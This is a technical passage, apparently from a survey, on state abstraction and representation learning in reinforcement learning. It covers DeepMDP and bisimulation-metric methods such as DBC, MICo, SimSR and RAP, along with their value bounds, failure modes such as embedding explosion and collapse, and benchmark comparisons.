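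Fitting a model to one value function matches the tighter form of Subramanian and colleagues' bound, but such a model guarantees less than a DeepMDP with a small $L_P$. By duality, $L_P$ limits the error in the expected next-state value for every value function up to a given steepness, including ones the agent has not learned yet. A model fitted to one value function may fail when that function changes. Value-aware model learning, a 2017 method described in *On Training in Imagination*, lies between the two because it trains the model against the worst case over a chosen class of value functions.

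*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves a bound that makes the role of the value function explicit. It encodes a state and action together as a vector $z$, and predicts the reward as $z^\top w_r$, the next vector as $z^\top W_p$ and the value as $z^\top w$. The value error is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}\big|z^\top w_r-\mathbb{E}[r]\big|+\max_{s,a}\big|\big(z^\top W_p-\mathbb{E}[z']\big)\,w\big|\Big).$$

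An error in the next vector matters only through its component along the value weights $w$. For nonlinear encoders, the paper instead proves an exact result. If the vectors determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next encoded state, then the value of any policy that acts on the vectors is a function of them.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn several tasks from stored data and must work out which one they face. It splits the value error of any latent policy into three parts, which come from information the encoder discards, errors in the latent model, and mistakes about the task. Both of these papers bound the value error. Such a bound gives a bound on lost reward only if it covers the best policies of both the latent problem and the ground problem. *Deep SPI* (2025) measures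 DeepMDP-style losses on the states that a data-collecting policy visits, and its guarantee covers latent policies close to that policy.

None of this theory implies that an agent that performs well has learned an accurate model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three latent world models on continuous control tasks and measured how well their latent predictions stayed consistent with the real environment over several steps. High reward did not imply accurate dynamics, particularly when the agents learned from pixels. Recovering the state from images was only part of the difficulty, since a nonlinear relation between state and observation could make the dynamics much harder to learn even when the observations contained the relevant information.

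*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies when an encoder recovers the true latent state up to a rotation. When it does, planning with the rotated state gives exactly the same value and plan as planning with the true state, provided that rotation does not change the costs. Few costs meet this condition. Distance from the origin does, but distance from any other fixed goal does not unless the agent also passes the goal through the encoder.

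## Training an embedding whose distances match a bisimulation metric

When a DeepMDP's losses are small, states with nearby vectors behave alike, but two states that behave identically can still have very different vectors. This matters for images, because the encoder may give very different vectors to two pictures of a robot in the same pose against different scenery. A more direct method is to train the encoder so that the distance between any two vectors equals the bisimulation distance between their states. Such an encoder would give both pictures the same vector. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2021) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. They believed it was the first method to learn such an embedding by gradient descent.

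### How Deep Bisimulation for Control works

DBC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an agent for tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. SAC adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward, so its policy stays random. At each training step, DBC draws a batch of past transitions from the replay buffer and makes three updates in turn:

1. It trains the critic and the actor as SAC does, and lets the critic's errors adjust the encoder too.
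2. It shuffles a copy of the batch, so that each transition $i$ gets a random partner $j$, and trains the encoder on the distances between partners.
3. It trains a transition model $\hat P$, which predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the next vector from the current vector and the action.

Zhang and colleagues found a single combined loss less stable than alternating updates. With $z=\phi(s)$, the second update minimises

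$$J(\phi)=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the current distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The other two terms make up its target, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next-state distributions. The bars mark a stop-gradient, so the update changes the two vectors but not the target. Suppose the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, the predicted distributions are 2 apart and $\gamma=0.99$. The target is then $0.2+1.98=2.18$. If the vectors are 3 apart, the training loss is $0.82^2\approx0.67$, and the update moves them closer together.

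$W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root at the end. DBC uses it because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. If the coordinates are independent, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, then

$$W_2=\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. This replaces the transport problem that makes the exact metric so expensive.

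### Where the training departs from the theory

The target resembles the equation for the policy-specific metric, but the differences can change the resulting distances. $W_2$ is never smaller than the original Wasserstein distance, and it is about 25% larger for two Gaussians with the same mean and different standard deviations. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the existing proofs of a unique metric don't cover DBC's combination of $W_2$, mismatched distances and a learned transition model.

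The mismatch arises because DBC sums the absolute coordinate differences between the current vectors but uses straight-line distance inside $W_2$. In the two-state example with $\delta=0.05$, the bisimulation distance between the states is 0.5 under the policy that always takes $a$. Suppose the encoder spreads the difference evenly over 50 coordinates, the size of DBC's vectors. The straight-line distance is then $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ times smaller than the sum $D$, so the training target is $D=0.05+0.9\,D/7.07$, which gives $D=0.057$. The states' values differ by 0.5 under this policy, so the learned distance no longer bounds the difference in value.

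DBC also compares single sampled rewards, whereas the metric compares average rewards. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, each action gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Under a policy that chooses actions by coin toss, the average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the policy-specific distance is 0. But two sampled rewards differ half the time, so the average target is $0.5+0.9\,D$, and training settles at $D=5$. The error is useful here, because merging these two states would be harmful. But the same error would also put two copies of $x_1$ that differ only in background 5 apart, and the method is supposed to merge those.

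The replay buffer also contains actions from earlier policies, while the metric is defined for the current one. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difference in the published code, which replaces the sum of absolute differences with a Huber distance averaged over the coordinates. The Huber distance is quadratic for small differences, so it violates the triangle inequality and isn't a metric. For points at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, the distance from 0 to 1 is 0.5, but the two shorter distances are 0.125 each and add up to only 0.25.

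### What the theorem needs

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the value error after merging states that are close under the metric. Their metric multiplies the reward term by $1-c$ and the future term by $c$. With $c=\gamma$, and in the scaling used in this report, the theorem becomes

$$|V^*(s)-\bar V^*(\phi(s))|\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where merged states are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the distances between vectors are wrong by up to $L$, the numerator becomes $2\varepsilon+2L$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of $L=0.1$ adds 20 to the bound, on a scale where values reach 100. The theorem limits the value error and gives no direct limit on lost reward.

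The proof in the appendix starts from the sharper bound of Ferns and colleagues and replaces each average distance with $2\varepsilon$. That bound requires the metric over all actions, because the abstract problem averages every action's reward over the whole group. Zhang and colleagues formally define the all-actions metric, but their Theorem 1 constructs a metric specific to the optimal policy, and the paper uses the same symbol in Theorem 2. The training loss also fits the embedding to a policy-specific metric.

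The theorem is false for that metric, as the two-state example with $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ shows. The distance between the states is 0 under the optimal policy, so the theorem would imply zero value error, but merging them gives an abstract value of 5 instead of 10.

The example also works with the paper's reward $R(s)$, which depends on the state and not on the action, if the actions lead to different states. Suppose the reward is 0 in both $x_1$ and $x_2$. From $x_1$, action $a$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and $b$ leads to one that always gives 0. From $x_2$, the two actions are swapped. The optimal policy reaches the rewarding state from both, so their distance under it is again 0, and both have value 9. If an abstraction merges $x_1$ with $x_2$ and keeps the other two states separate, each action has an even chance of reaching the rewarding state,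 and the abstract value is 4.5.

| Version with $\delta=1$ | Metric | $d(x_1,x_2)$ | Bound on the value error | Actual value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions pay directly | All actions | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Actions pay directly | Optimal policy only | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Actions lead to a paying state | All actions | 9 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Actions lead to a paying state | Optimal policy only | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

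In the second version, a lifted policy that always takes $a$ earns nothing from $x_2$ and loses the full 9. The two states are at distance zero but need opposite actions, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that closer states are more likely to share their best actions. In practice, the critic's error also trains the encoder and still pushes the vectors apart, but this separation comes from learning values, not from the metric.

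### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC in 2021 on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent controls simulated bodies, such as a cheetah and a walker, from images. They ran ten seeds per task and compared plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles and natural video. An agent that learned by reconstructing the image generally did best with plain backgrounds, but with natural video DBC did substantially better than agents based on reconstruction or contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognise related images. The baselines did not include plain SAC, which later turned out to matter.

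They also built a driving task in the CARLA simulator. The agent had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles, using five cameras that together covered 300 degrees. The results after 100,000 training steps were as follows.

| Measure, over 100 episodes | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance, metres | 123 | 107 | 179 |
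| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove furthest, but DeepMDP had less severe crashes. With three seeds and 100 episodes, the difference between DBC's 24% and DeepMDP's 17% is about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The difference between DBC and SAC's 12% is about 2.2 standard errors, without accounting for variation between seeds.

### Embeddings that explode or collapse

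Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC can fail in two opposite ways. In the first, the vectors grow without limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, bisimulation distances are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, but DBC's target depends on a learned transition model, which can predict vectors that no real state has. If the model overstates the distance between next states by 2% and $\gamma=0.99$, each round of updates multiplies the distance by about 1.01. After 500 rounds, a distance of 1 grows to about 130, above the true maximum of 100.

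To fix this, they shrink any encoder output or model prediction longer than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ to that length, so no two vectors can be further apart than the true maximum distance. They prove that a unique metric exists, and stays within this limit, if the set of possible states is closed and bounded and the model's predictions stay inside it.

The second failure is representation collapse, which a policy-specific metric can itself cause. If the current policy earns the same reward everywhere, the policy-specific distance between any two states is zero. This is common early in training when rewards are rare. The all-actions metric avoids it because it includes actions that would reach a reward even if the policy never takes them.

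A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Draw two states independently, each with the long-run frequency at which the policy visits it, and suppose transitions are deterministic. The next two states then have the same distribution as the first two, so the average distance $m$ satisfies $m=\bar\rho+\gamma m$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average reward difference. Hence

$$m=\frac{\bar\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

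If the policy earns a reward of 1 once in every thousand steps, two random states differ in reward about 0.2% of the time, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the average distance is 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 10. An encoder that maps every state to one point is therefore wrong by only 0.02 on average. This failure is permanent, because the policy receives only the encoder's vectors and cannot learn to reach the reward if they carry no information. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence by assuming that the policy improves continuously, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that a collapsed encoder undermines this assumption.

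One proposed remedy for collapse is an extra reward equal to the transition model's prediction error, up to a cap, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar states and makes rewards vary. Another is to train the encoder so that the agent's action can be predicted from the vectors of two consecutive states. This keeps information about what the agent can control, while still letting the encoder discard backgrounds that the agent can't influence.

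They also prove a bound on the error in $V^\pi$ that includes the errors of a trained network. In the scaling used here,

$$|V^\pi(s)-\bar V^\pi(\phi(s))|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(2\varepsilon+E_\phi+\frac{2E_r+2\gamma E_P}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Merged vectors are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, $E_\phi$ is the largest error in fitting the distances, $E_r$ is the largest reward error, and $E_P$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between predicted and true next states. The bound is most sensitive to errors in the transition model. With $\gamma=0.9$, a fitting error of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, while a transition error of 0.01 adds 1.8. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same transition error adds 198, which is more than the maximum possible value of 100.

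In experiments with ten seeds, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong changed the Cartpole balancing task so that it gave reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's vectors exploded and its returns did not recover, while the version with bounded vectors reached the maximum return. With added noise inputs, plain SAC also failed, but the version with bounded vectors and the extra reward still solved the task. Solving Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, required both the extra reward and the bound on the vectors. On two image-based control tasks with five seeds, the repaired method was far better than DBC. Compared with plain SAC, it was competitive without distractions and learned slightly faster with video backgrounds.

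### Later distances and the reason for each

Later methods mostly change one part of the target or one part of the distance between vectors. *MICo*'s independent draws removed both the transport problem and the transition model. *MICo* takes the next states directly from the replay buffer and gives the vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ the distance

$$U(x,y)=\frac{\|\phi(x)\|^2+\|\phi(y)\|^2}{2}+\beta\,\theta(x,y),$$

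where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\beta=0.1$. The distance from a state to itself is then the squared length of its vector, which lets the network represent the positive self-distances that independent draws create.

*MICo* added this loss to five agents that learn from Atari screens (DQN, Rainbow, QR-DQN, IQN and M-IQN) and ran each on 60 games with five seeds. It scored the agents relative to human players and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme games. The loss improved all five agents. Its best weight was 0.5 for the three agents that learn quantiles of the return and 0.01 for the other two. On twelve control tasks from images, SAC with the *MICo* loss did best. Replacing DBC's own loss with the *MICo* loss raised DBC to the level of plain SAC, so DBC's original loss had been making the agent worse on these tasks.

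In *SimSR*, Zang, Li and Wang (2021) criticised DBC for mixing two distances and *MICo* for its positive self-distance, which they argued could lead to collapse. Under the formula above, if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every self-distance is zero, so an exact fit would require every vector to shrink to zero length. *SimSR* scales every vector to length 1 and uses one minus the cosine of the angle as the distance, so a state is always at distance 0 from itself.

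Zang and colleagues prove that their update has the same solution as *MICo*'s, but with random transitions that solution has positive self-distances, which no cosine distance can reproduce. Luo and colleagues add that a cosine distance never exceeds 2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy-specific distance can reach 10, so the encoder cannot match distances above 2.

More generally, some sets of distances fit no arrangement of points in ordinary space. Suppose one state is 5 away from each of three others, which are all 10 from each other. The first state would have to be the midpoint of every pair of the others, which is impossible for three separate points. Four states that no action changes have these distances when $\gamma=0.9$ if their rewards for three actions are (½, ½, ½) for the first state and (0, 0, ½), (1, ½, 0) and (½, 1, 1) for the others. To address this,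 Roh and colleagues treat the choice of distance between vectors as an embedding problem and adapt the distance instead of fixing it in advance.

The mismatch between sampled and average rewards has prompted two opposite repairs. Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the definition and corrected the estimate. Their method, RAP, relies on the identity

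$$|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r_s-r_t)^2\big]-\mathrm{Var}(r_s)-\mathrm{Var}(r_t)},$$

for independently drawn rewards, with an extra network to predict the variances. For the coin-tossing policy, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.5-0.25-0.25}=0$, as it should be. RAP also compares average next states, which removes the part of the distance that random transitions create.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the definition of the metric instead. They consider two states in which a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability but through different actions. The policy-specific distance between these states is 0 even though the policy acts differently in them, which they regard as a defect. They define the reward gap as the average absolute difference between rewards sampled from the two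 states, which is 0.5 here. The drawback is that two exact copies of the first state would also be at least 0.5 apart.

More importantly, the method compares state-action pairs rather than single states. A second network combines the state's vector with an action, and training fits the distances between these combined vectors to a target. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, taking $a$ earns 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, so an encoder that gives both states the same vector cannot fit the target once the buffer contains both transitions. Training therefore penalizes the harmful merge that a policy-specific distance between states allows.

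Their other change is to have the agent learn a weight $c$, multiplying the reward difference by $1-c$ and the future distance by $c$. They argue that the balance between the short and the long term should vary between tasks and over training. But $c$ is trained to make the distances easiest to fit, while their value bound assumes $c=\gamma$. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the earlier result on distances that discount the future too heavily allows a difference in value of up to 196 that the distances don't account for, which is more than the largest possible difference.

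They tested the revision by adding it to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly shifted images, on nine control tasks with three seeds and plain backgrounds. The original *MICo* and *SimSR* losses each lowered DrQ-v2's score on seven of the nine tasks. The revised *MICo* scored higher than DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and the revised *SimSR* did so on all nine. The revision raised *MICo*'s score on Reacher Hard from 307 to 963 out of 1,000. However, TACO, a more complex agent, scored higher than the revised *MICo* on six tasks and higher than the revised *SimSR* on seven. The scores for DrQ-v2 and TACO came from an earlier paper, which averaged six seeds.

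*Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a metric that doesn't depend on the policy, arguing that tying the metric to a changing policy can make the vectors less informative and increase the data an agent needs. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) extends metric learning to exploration, starting from the policy-specific metric and the squared difference between latent and bisimulation distances. Such a metric is hard to use for exploration because all distances are zero until the agent has found some reward.

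*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) drops the explicit distance and treats losses for predicting rewards and next states as a substitute for it. Its bound on the error in action values assumes that latent distances approximate the metric. As with DeepMDP, small prediction losses do not ensure that they do.

### The 2025 comparison

Luo and colleagues tested whether the distances caused the gains these papers reported. They compared DBC, DBC with bounded vectors, *MICo*, *SimSR* and RAP against plain SAC and DeepMDP, using SAC as the underlying agent throughout. They ran these on 20 control tasks where the agent receives the body's measurements, with 12 seeds, and 14 where it receives images, with five seeds. With the different kinds of noise, this made 370 configurations.

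The tasks with measurements had up to 128 added inputs of random noise, or noise with a standard deviation of up to 8. In a harder version, the measurements and the noise were also multiplied by a random matrix, so every input contained noise. The image tasks used plain backgrounds, still pictures and videos in greyscale or colour, and random noise in every background pixel. The background filled 92.6% to 99.7% of the image.

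SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP on most tasks with images. DBC did worst overall. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, did well on both kinds of task. For them, greyscale video, the standard test in earlier papers, was barely harder than a plain background, so a good score on it is weak evidence that an agent can ignore distractions. Random noise in the background pixels was the hardest setting.

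Further experiments traced *SimSR*'s success to two other components, its loss for predicting the next vector and its normalisation of the vectors. Without the loss, its performance dropped sharply. To test normalisation, Luo and colleagues gave the other agents layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. Unlike vectors of fixed length 1, the rescaled vectors can represent large distances. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 on four of the six tasks they examined, without and then with this layer.

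| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | *SimSR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 635, then 535 | 348, then 776 | 24, then 343 | 761, then 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234, then 484 | 381, then 891 | 220, then 291 | 847, then 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178, then 496 | 168, then 926 | 98, then 96 | 885, then 917 |
| Hopper, hop | 0, then 12 | 31, then 195 | 0, then 6 | 234, then 207 |

With the extra layer, DeepMDP, which uses no metric, performed about as well as *SimSR*. RAP's good results on images don't support metric learning either, because Luo and colleagues ran it with the settings from its published code, which give the angle between vectors a weight of one millionth. They note that this almost disables the metric.

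They also measured how well each encoder ignores noise. For a given observation, $P$ is the average distance from its vector to the vectors of observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and $N$ is the average distance to the vectors of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is $(N-P)/(N+P)$. It equals 1 if noise has no effect on the vectors, and 0 if noisy copies of a state are as far apart on average as randomly chosen observations.

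To isolate the effect of the metric, they let a SAC agent collect the data and trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. This encoder ignored some of the noise, but less of it than an encoder trained only to predict its own next vector. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve the results. The metric loss takes about as much computing time as the prediction loss, so it is hard to justify on these tasks.

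The all-actions metric gives a distance of zero to two images that differ only in the background. A policy-specific metric guarantees this only if the policy ignores the background, and Luo and colleagues show that an optimal policy might not. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while action $b$ gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$ both actions are worth 0.9, so a policy that takes $a$ in front of a blue wall and $b$ in front of a green one is optimal. The policy-specific distance between the two images is $0.9+0.9\times1=1.8$, so the loss trains the encoder to separate them.

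Luo and colleagues tested only continuous control with one underlying agent, so they did not test *MICo*'s gains on Atari. To compare the metrics alone, they left out the extra reward and the action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to prevent collapse. Few of the benchmark's tasks also had sparse rewards, where those additions help most.

### When the reward function changes

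All of these distances depend on rewards, except those designed to leave them out, so an encoder trained for one task may merge states that another task needs to keep apart. Zhang and colleagues claim that DBC's vectors carry over to a new reward if everything that influences the new reward also influenced the old one. Their example is a robot that learns to walk and then has to run, since both rewards depend on its forward speed. They do not expect the same vectors to work for picking up objects, because objects do not affect walking and the encoder will have left them out.

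They tested the claim by training an encoder on walking, freezing it, and training new SAC agents on its output to stand and to run. In experiments with ten seeds and moving circles in the background, they report that the frozen encoder was sufficient for both tasks.

The claim does not hold in general, even for exact distances. The proof shows that a change in a relevant factor can produce a positive distance, but not that it always does. Suppose each state has a fixed speed that no action changes. The walking reward is 1 for any speed above 1 metre per second, the running reward is 1 for any speed above 8, and both are otherwise 0. Under the walking reward, states with speeds of 2 and 9 are at distance 0, so the encoder gives them the same vector. Under the running reward with $\gamma=0.9$, their values are 0 and 10, even though both rewards depend only on speed.

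*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) leaves out the reward term so that the same vectors can serve many tasks. It compares states only by how they evolve under the same actions, and a planner later uses the vectors to solve a given task. Without the reward term, the equation for the metric becomes $d=\gamma W_d$, whose only bounded solution is zero for every pair of states. Such a method therefore needs some other part of the training to prevent collapse. Like the reward-free conditions of Allen and colleagues, it also can't detect differences that appear only in the rewards, such as the one between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-state example.

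## What is guaranteed for a trained network

Most of the quantities that the bounds require are unknown for a trained network, although all of them can be computed on a small problem. The network's error cannot be checked in every state, and its outputs may change more sharply between nearby inputs than any test reveals. Its policy changes while it is still learning the distances, and a fixed data set may lack transitions that those distances depend on. Small examples show how much harm each of these gaps can do. For small latent models, numerical values can also be obtained.

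### Small average errors can hide large ones

DeepMDP's worst-case bound uses the largest prediction errors over all states and actions, but training lowers an average over batches of transitions. In a game that is hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may never see most of the states, so nobody can measure the largest errors. Gelada and colleagues therefore also proved bounds for average losses. Take a policy $\pi$ that acts on the encoder's vectors, and let $\xi(s)$ be the share of time it spends in state $s$ in the long run. Let $L_R^\pi$ and $L_P^\pi$ be the reward and transition errors, averaged over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. If the latent value function of $\pi$ has Lipschitz constant $K_V$, then

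$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar Q^\pi(\phi(s),a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{L_R^\pi+\gamma K_V L_P^\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The formula is the same as in the worst case, but both sides are now averages. For two particular states $s$ and $t$, the bound has an extra factor that grows as the agent visits them less often:

$$|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\;\le\;K_V\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\|+\frac{L_R^\pi+\gamma K_V L_P^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\xi(s)}+\frac{1}{\xi(t)}\Big).$$

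Suppose the encoder merges two states, the average reward error is 0.001, there is no transition error and $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent spends 10% of its time in each state, their values differ by at most 0.2. If it spends 1% in each, the bound is 2, and at 0.2% it is 10, which is vacuous. In an environment with continuous states, the chance of visiting one exact state is usually zero, which makes the bound infinite.

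A tighter proof could not remove the factor. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, suppose only one run in a thousand starts in $x_2$. The encoder merges the states, the model predicts a reward of 1 for action $a$, and the agent always takes $a$, so it earns nothing when it starts in $x_2$. The prediction is exact in $x_1$ and wrong by 1 in $x_2$, so the training loss, which is the average reward error, is only 0.001. The first bound limits the average value error to 0.01, which equals the actual error. The second limits the difference in value between the two states to 10.01, and the actual difference is 10.

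These bounds also concern the value error of the agent's own policy, which can be zero while the agent misses most of the available reward. Suppose that in the starting state one action gives a reward of 0.1 and keeps the agent there, while the other gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 0 in that second state. The agent therefore stays where it is, and its predictions are exact for everything it visits, so both average losses are zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, its discounted return is 1 instead of 9.

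Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the lost reward itself. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected value of a policy from a given distribution of starting states. For each policy, $E_R$ is the average reward error, and $E_P$ is the average transition error, summed over the groups. Both averages follow that policy's visits, with later visits discounted. Then

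$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\phi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{\pi\,\in\,\{\pi^*,\,\pi_\phi\}}\Big(E_R(\pi)+\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}E_P(\pi)\Big).$$

In the example, the lifted policy's term in the sum is zero. The optimal policy spends 90% of its discounted time in the state with reward 1, where the reward error is 1, so the bound is $0.9/0.1=9$, while the actual loss is 8. An agent can estimate the lifted policy's term by running that policy, but the other term depends on which states the optimal policy would visit, which is unknown.

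Overrating an unfamiliar region causes a different failure. In an example from *Deep SPI*, the policy that collects the data almost never takes an action that leads to a region of negative rewards. The region therefore hardly affects the average losses, and the world model assigns a reward of 20 to one of its latent states. A planner using the model sends the agent there. The agent then discovers the mistake, whereas an agent that underrates a region may never visit it and so never find out.

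### How steep a network is

The bounds use Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on steepness, but samples can only provide lower limits. If the steepest slope between any two sampled vectors is 3, the true constant is at least 3, but it may be far larger between unsampled vectors. A network's weights do provide an upper limit, the product of the layers' constants, but it is often much too large. If three layers can each double a distance, the product is 8, far above the 1.01 that DeepMDP's condition on $K_P$ allows when $\gamma=0.99$. The gradient penalty that Gelada and colleagues used discourages steepness at the points where training applies it and guarantees nothing elsewhere.

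The bounds for average losses also need a Lipschitz constant $K_V$ for the policy's own value function, which can be steep even if the latent model is not. Suppose the latent space is a line, action $a$ pays 1 everywhere, $b$ pays 0 everywhere, and neither moves the agent. The model's rewards don't vary with the vector, but if a half-trained policy takes $a$ to the left of zero and $b$ to the right, two vectors 0.01 apart on opposite sides of zero have values of 10 and 0 when $\gamma=0.9$, so $K_V$ is at least 1,000. Gelada and colleagues prove that such a constant exists for the optimal latent policy and for policies that act the same way everywhere. They note that little is known about which other policies have one.

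### A policy that changes while the agent learns the distances

A policy-specific metric belongs to one policy, and training keeps changing the policy. The procedure of Kemertas and Jepson therefore updates the metric in every round of policy improvement. A round that starts the metric from zero leaves an error of up to $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ after $n$ updates. A round can instead start from the previous metric, in which case it has to correct the previous error plus the amount by which the metric has moved. If the new policy takes the improved action with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise acts as before, the metric moves by at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Each round then shrinks the total by $\gamma^n$, so the error settles at or below

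$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}\cdot\frac{2\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, 50 updates per round and $\alpha=0.01$, this is 0.010, compared with 0.052 when starting from zero. Smaller policy updates therefore give a more accurate metric for the same computation, but the policy improves more slowly.

Kemertas and Jepson's theorem for this version requires a very small step size $\alpha$, at most 4.5% with 50 updates per round and 0.03% with 28. Even then, as noted earlier, the limit on the loss of oscillating policies is vacuous at a grouping radius of 0.1. The experiments also included deliberate errors of 0.05 to 0.1 in the improvement step, and these errors alone add 5 to 10 to the limit.

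The algorithm did much better than the theorem guarantees. On problems with 200 states, starting each round with the metric at zero failed when rounds had few updates, while starting from the previous metric succeeded even with one update per round. The best results came from large policy steps at first and steps of about 1.6% later. None of this carries over directly to a method such as Deep Bisimulation for Control. Each of its rounds is a single gradient step, its critic is only encouraged to give similar values to similar states, and Kemertas and Jepson point out that mixing two neural policies in fixed proportions is not simple.

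Changing the policy can also make a previously harmless merge harmful. In a second example from *Deep SPI*, the agent moves from its starting state to $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and to $s_3$ with probability $\epsilon$, and the encoder merges $s_2$ and $s_3$. Action $a_2$ gives 2 in $s_2$ and $-2/\epsilon$ in $s_3$, which is $-20$ when $\epsilon=0.1$. While the agent takes $a_2$ only once in a thousand visits, the two states have almost the same value and the merge seems reasonable. If it has tried $a_2$ five times, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that it has never done so in $s_3$. In that case, it has only seen $a_2$ give 2 and has no evidence that the states should be separated. A policy that switches to $a_2$ earns $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$ on average.

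*Deep SPI* limits each update so that the probability of any action is multiplied by a factor between $2-C$ and $C$, with $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C=1.2$, an action that starts at 1% needs at least 22 updates to exceed 50%, and the agent collects new data along the way. The paper proves that these updates never make the policy worse and converge to the optimal value, provided that there are finitely many states and actions, the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and the agent knows exactly how much better each action is. That theorem does not involve an encoder. Other theorems show that when the DeepMDP losses are small and updates stay within the limits, a policy improvement measured in the world model carries over to the real environment up to a bounded error. On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or exceeded DeepMDP and PPO, a widely used algorithm that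 also restricts policy updates.

### Learning from a fixed data set

An agent that learns from a fixed data set cannot go back to a state to correct its distances. If a state appears in the data only as the end of a transition, with no record of what happens next, training never corrects its distances. These errors spread because the training target for the distance between two states includes the discounted distance between their next states. Suppose the network puts two such states 3 apart although they behave identically. With $\gamma=0.9$, training sets the distance between their predecessors 2.7 too high, and the distance one step further back 2.43 too high.

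Missing transitions can also make value estimates grow without limit. Suppose the network represents one state by the number 1 and the state that follows it by the number 2, and estimates each state's value as its number times a weight $w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. If the data contain only the transition from the first state to the second, each round of fitting sets $w$ to $0.9\times2w=1.8w$, and the estimate grows by 80% per round. If the data also contain equally many transitions from the second state to the end of the episode, each round multiplies $w$ by 0.36 and the estimate converges to zero.

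Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, ask which vectors prevent this kind of divergence when the goal is to estimate the value of a fixed target policy. Their method, KROPE, measures similarity instead of distance. For two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$,

$$k(x,y)=1-\frac{|r_x-r_y|}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x',y')\big],$$

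where the target policy chooses the next actions and the two next pairs are independent draws, as in *MICo*. The encoder learns vectors whose dot products equal $k$. If they do so exactly, then repeatedly fitting a linear value function to the vectors always converges.

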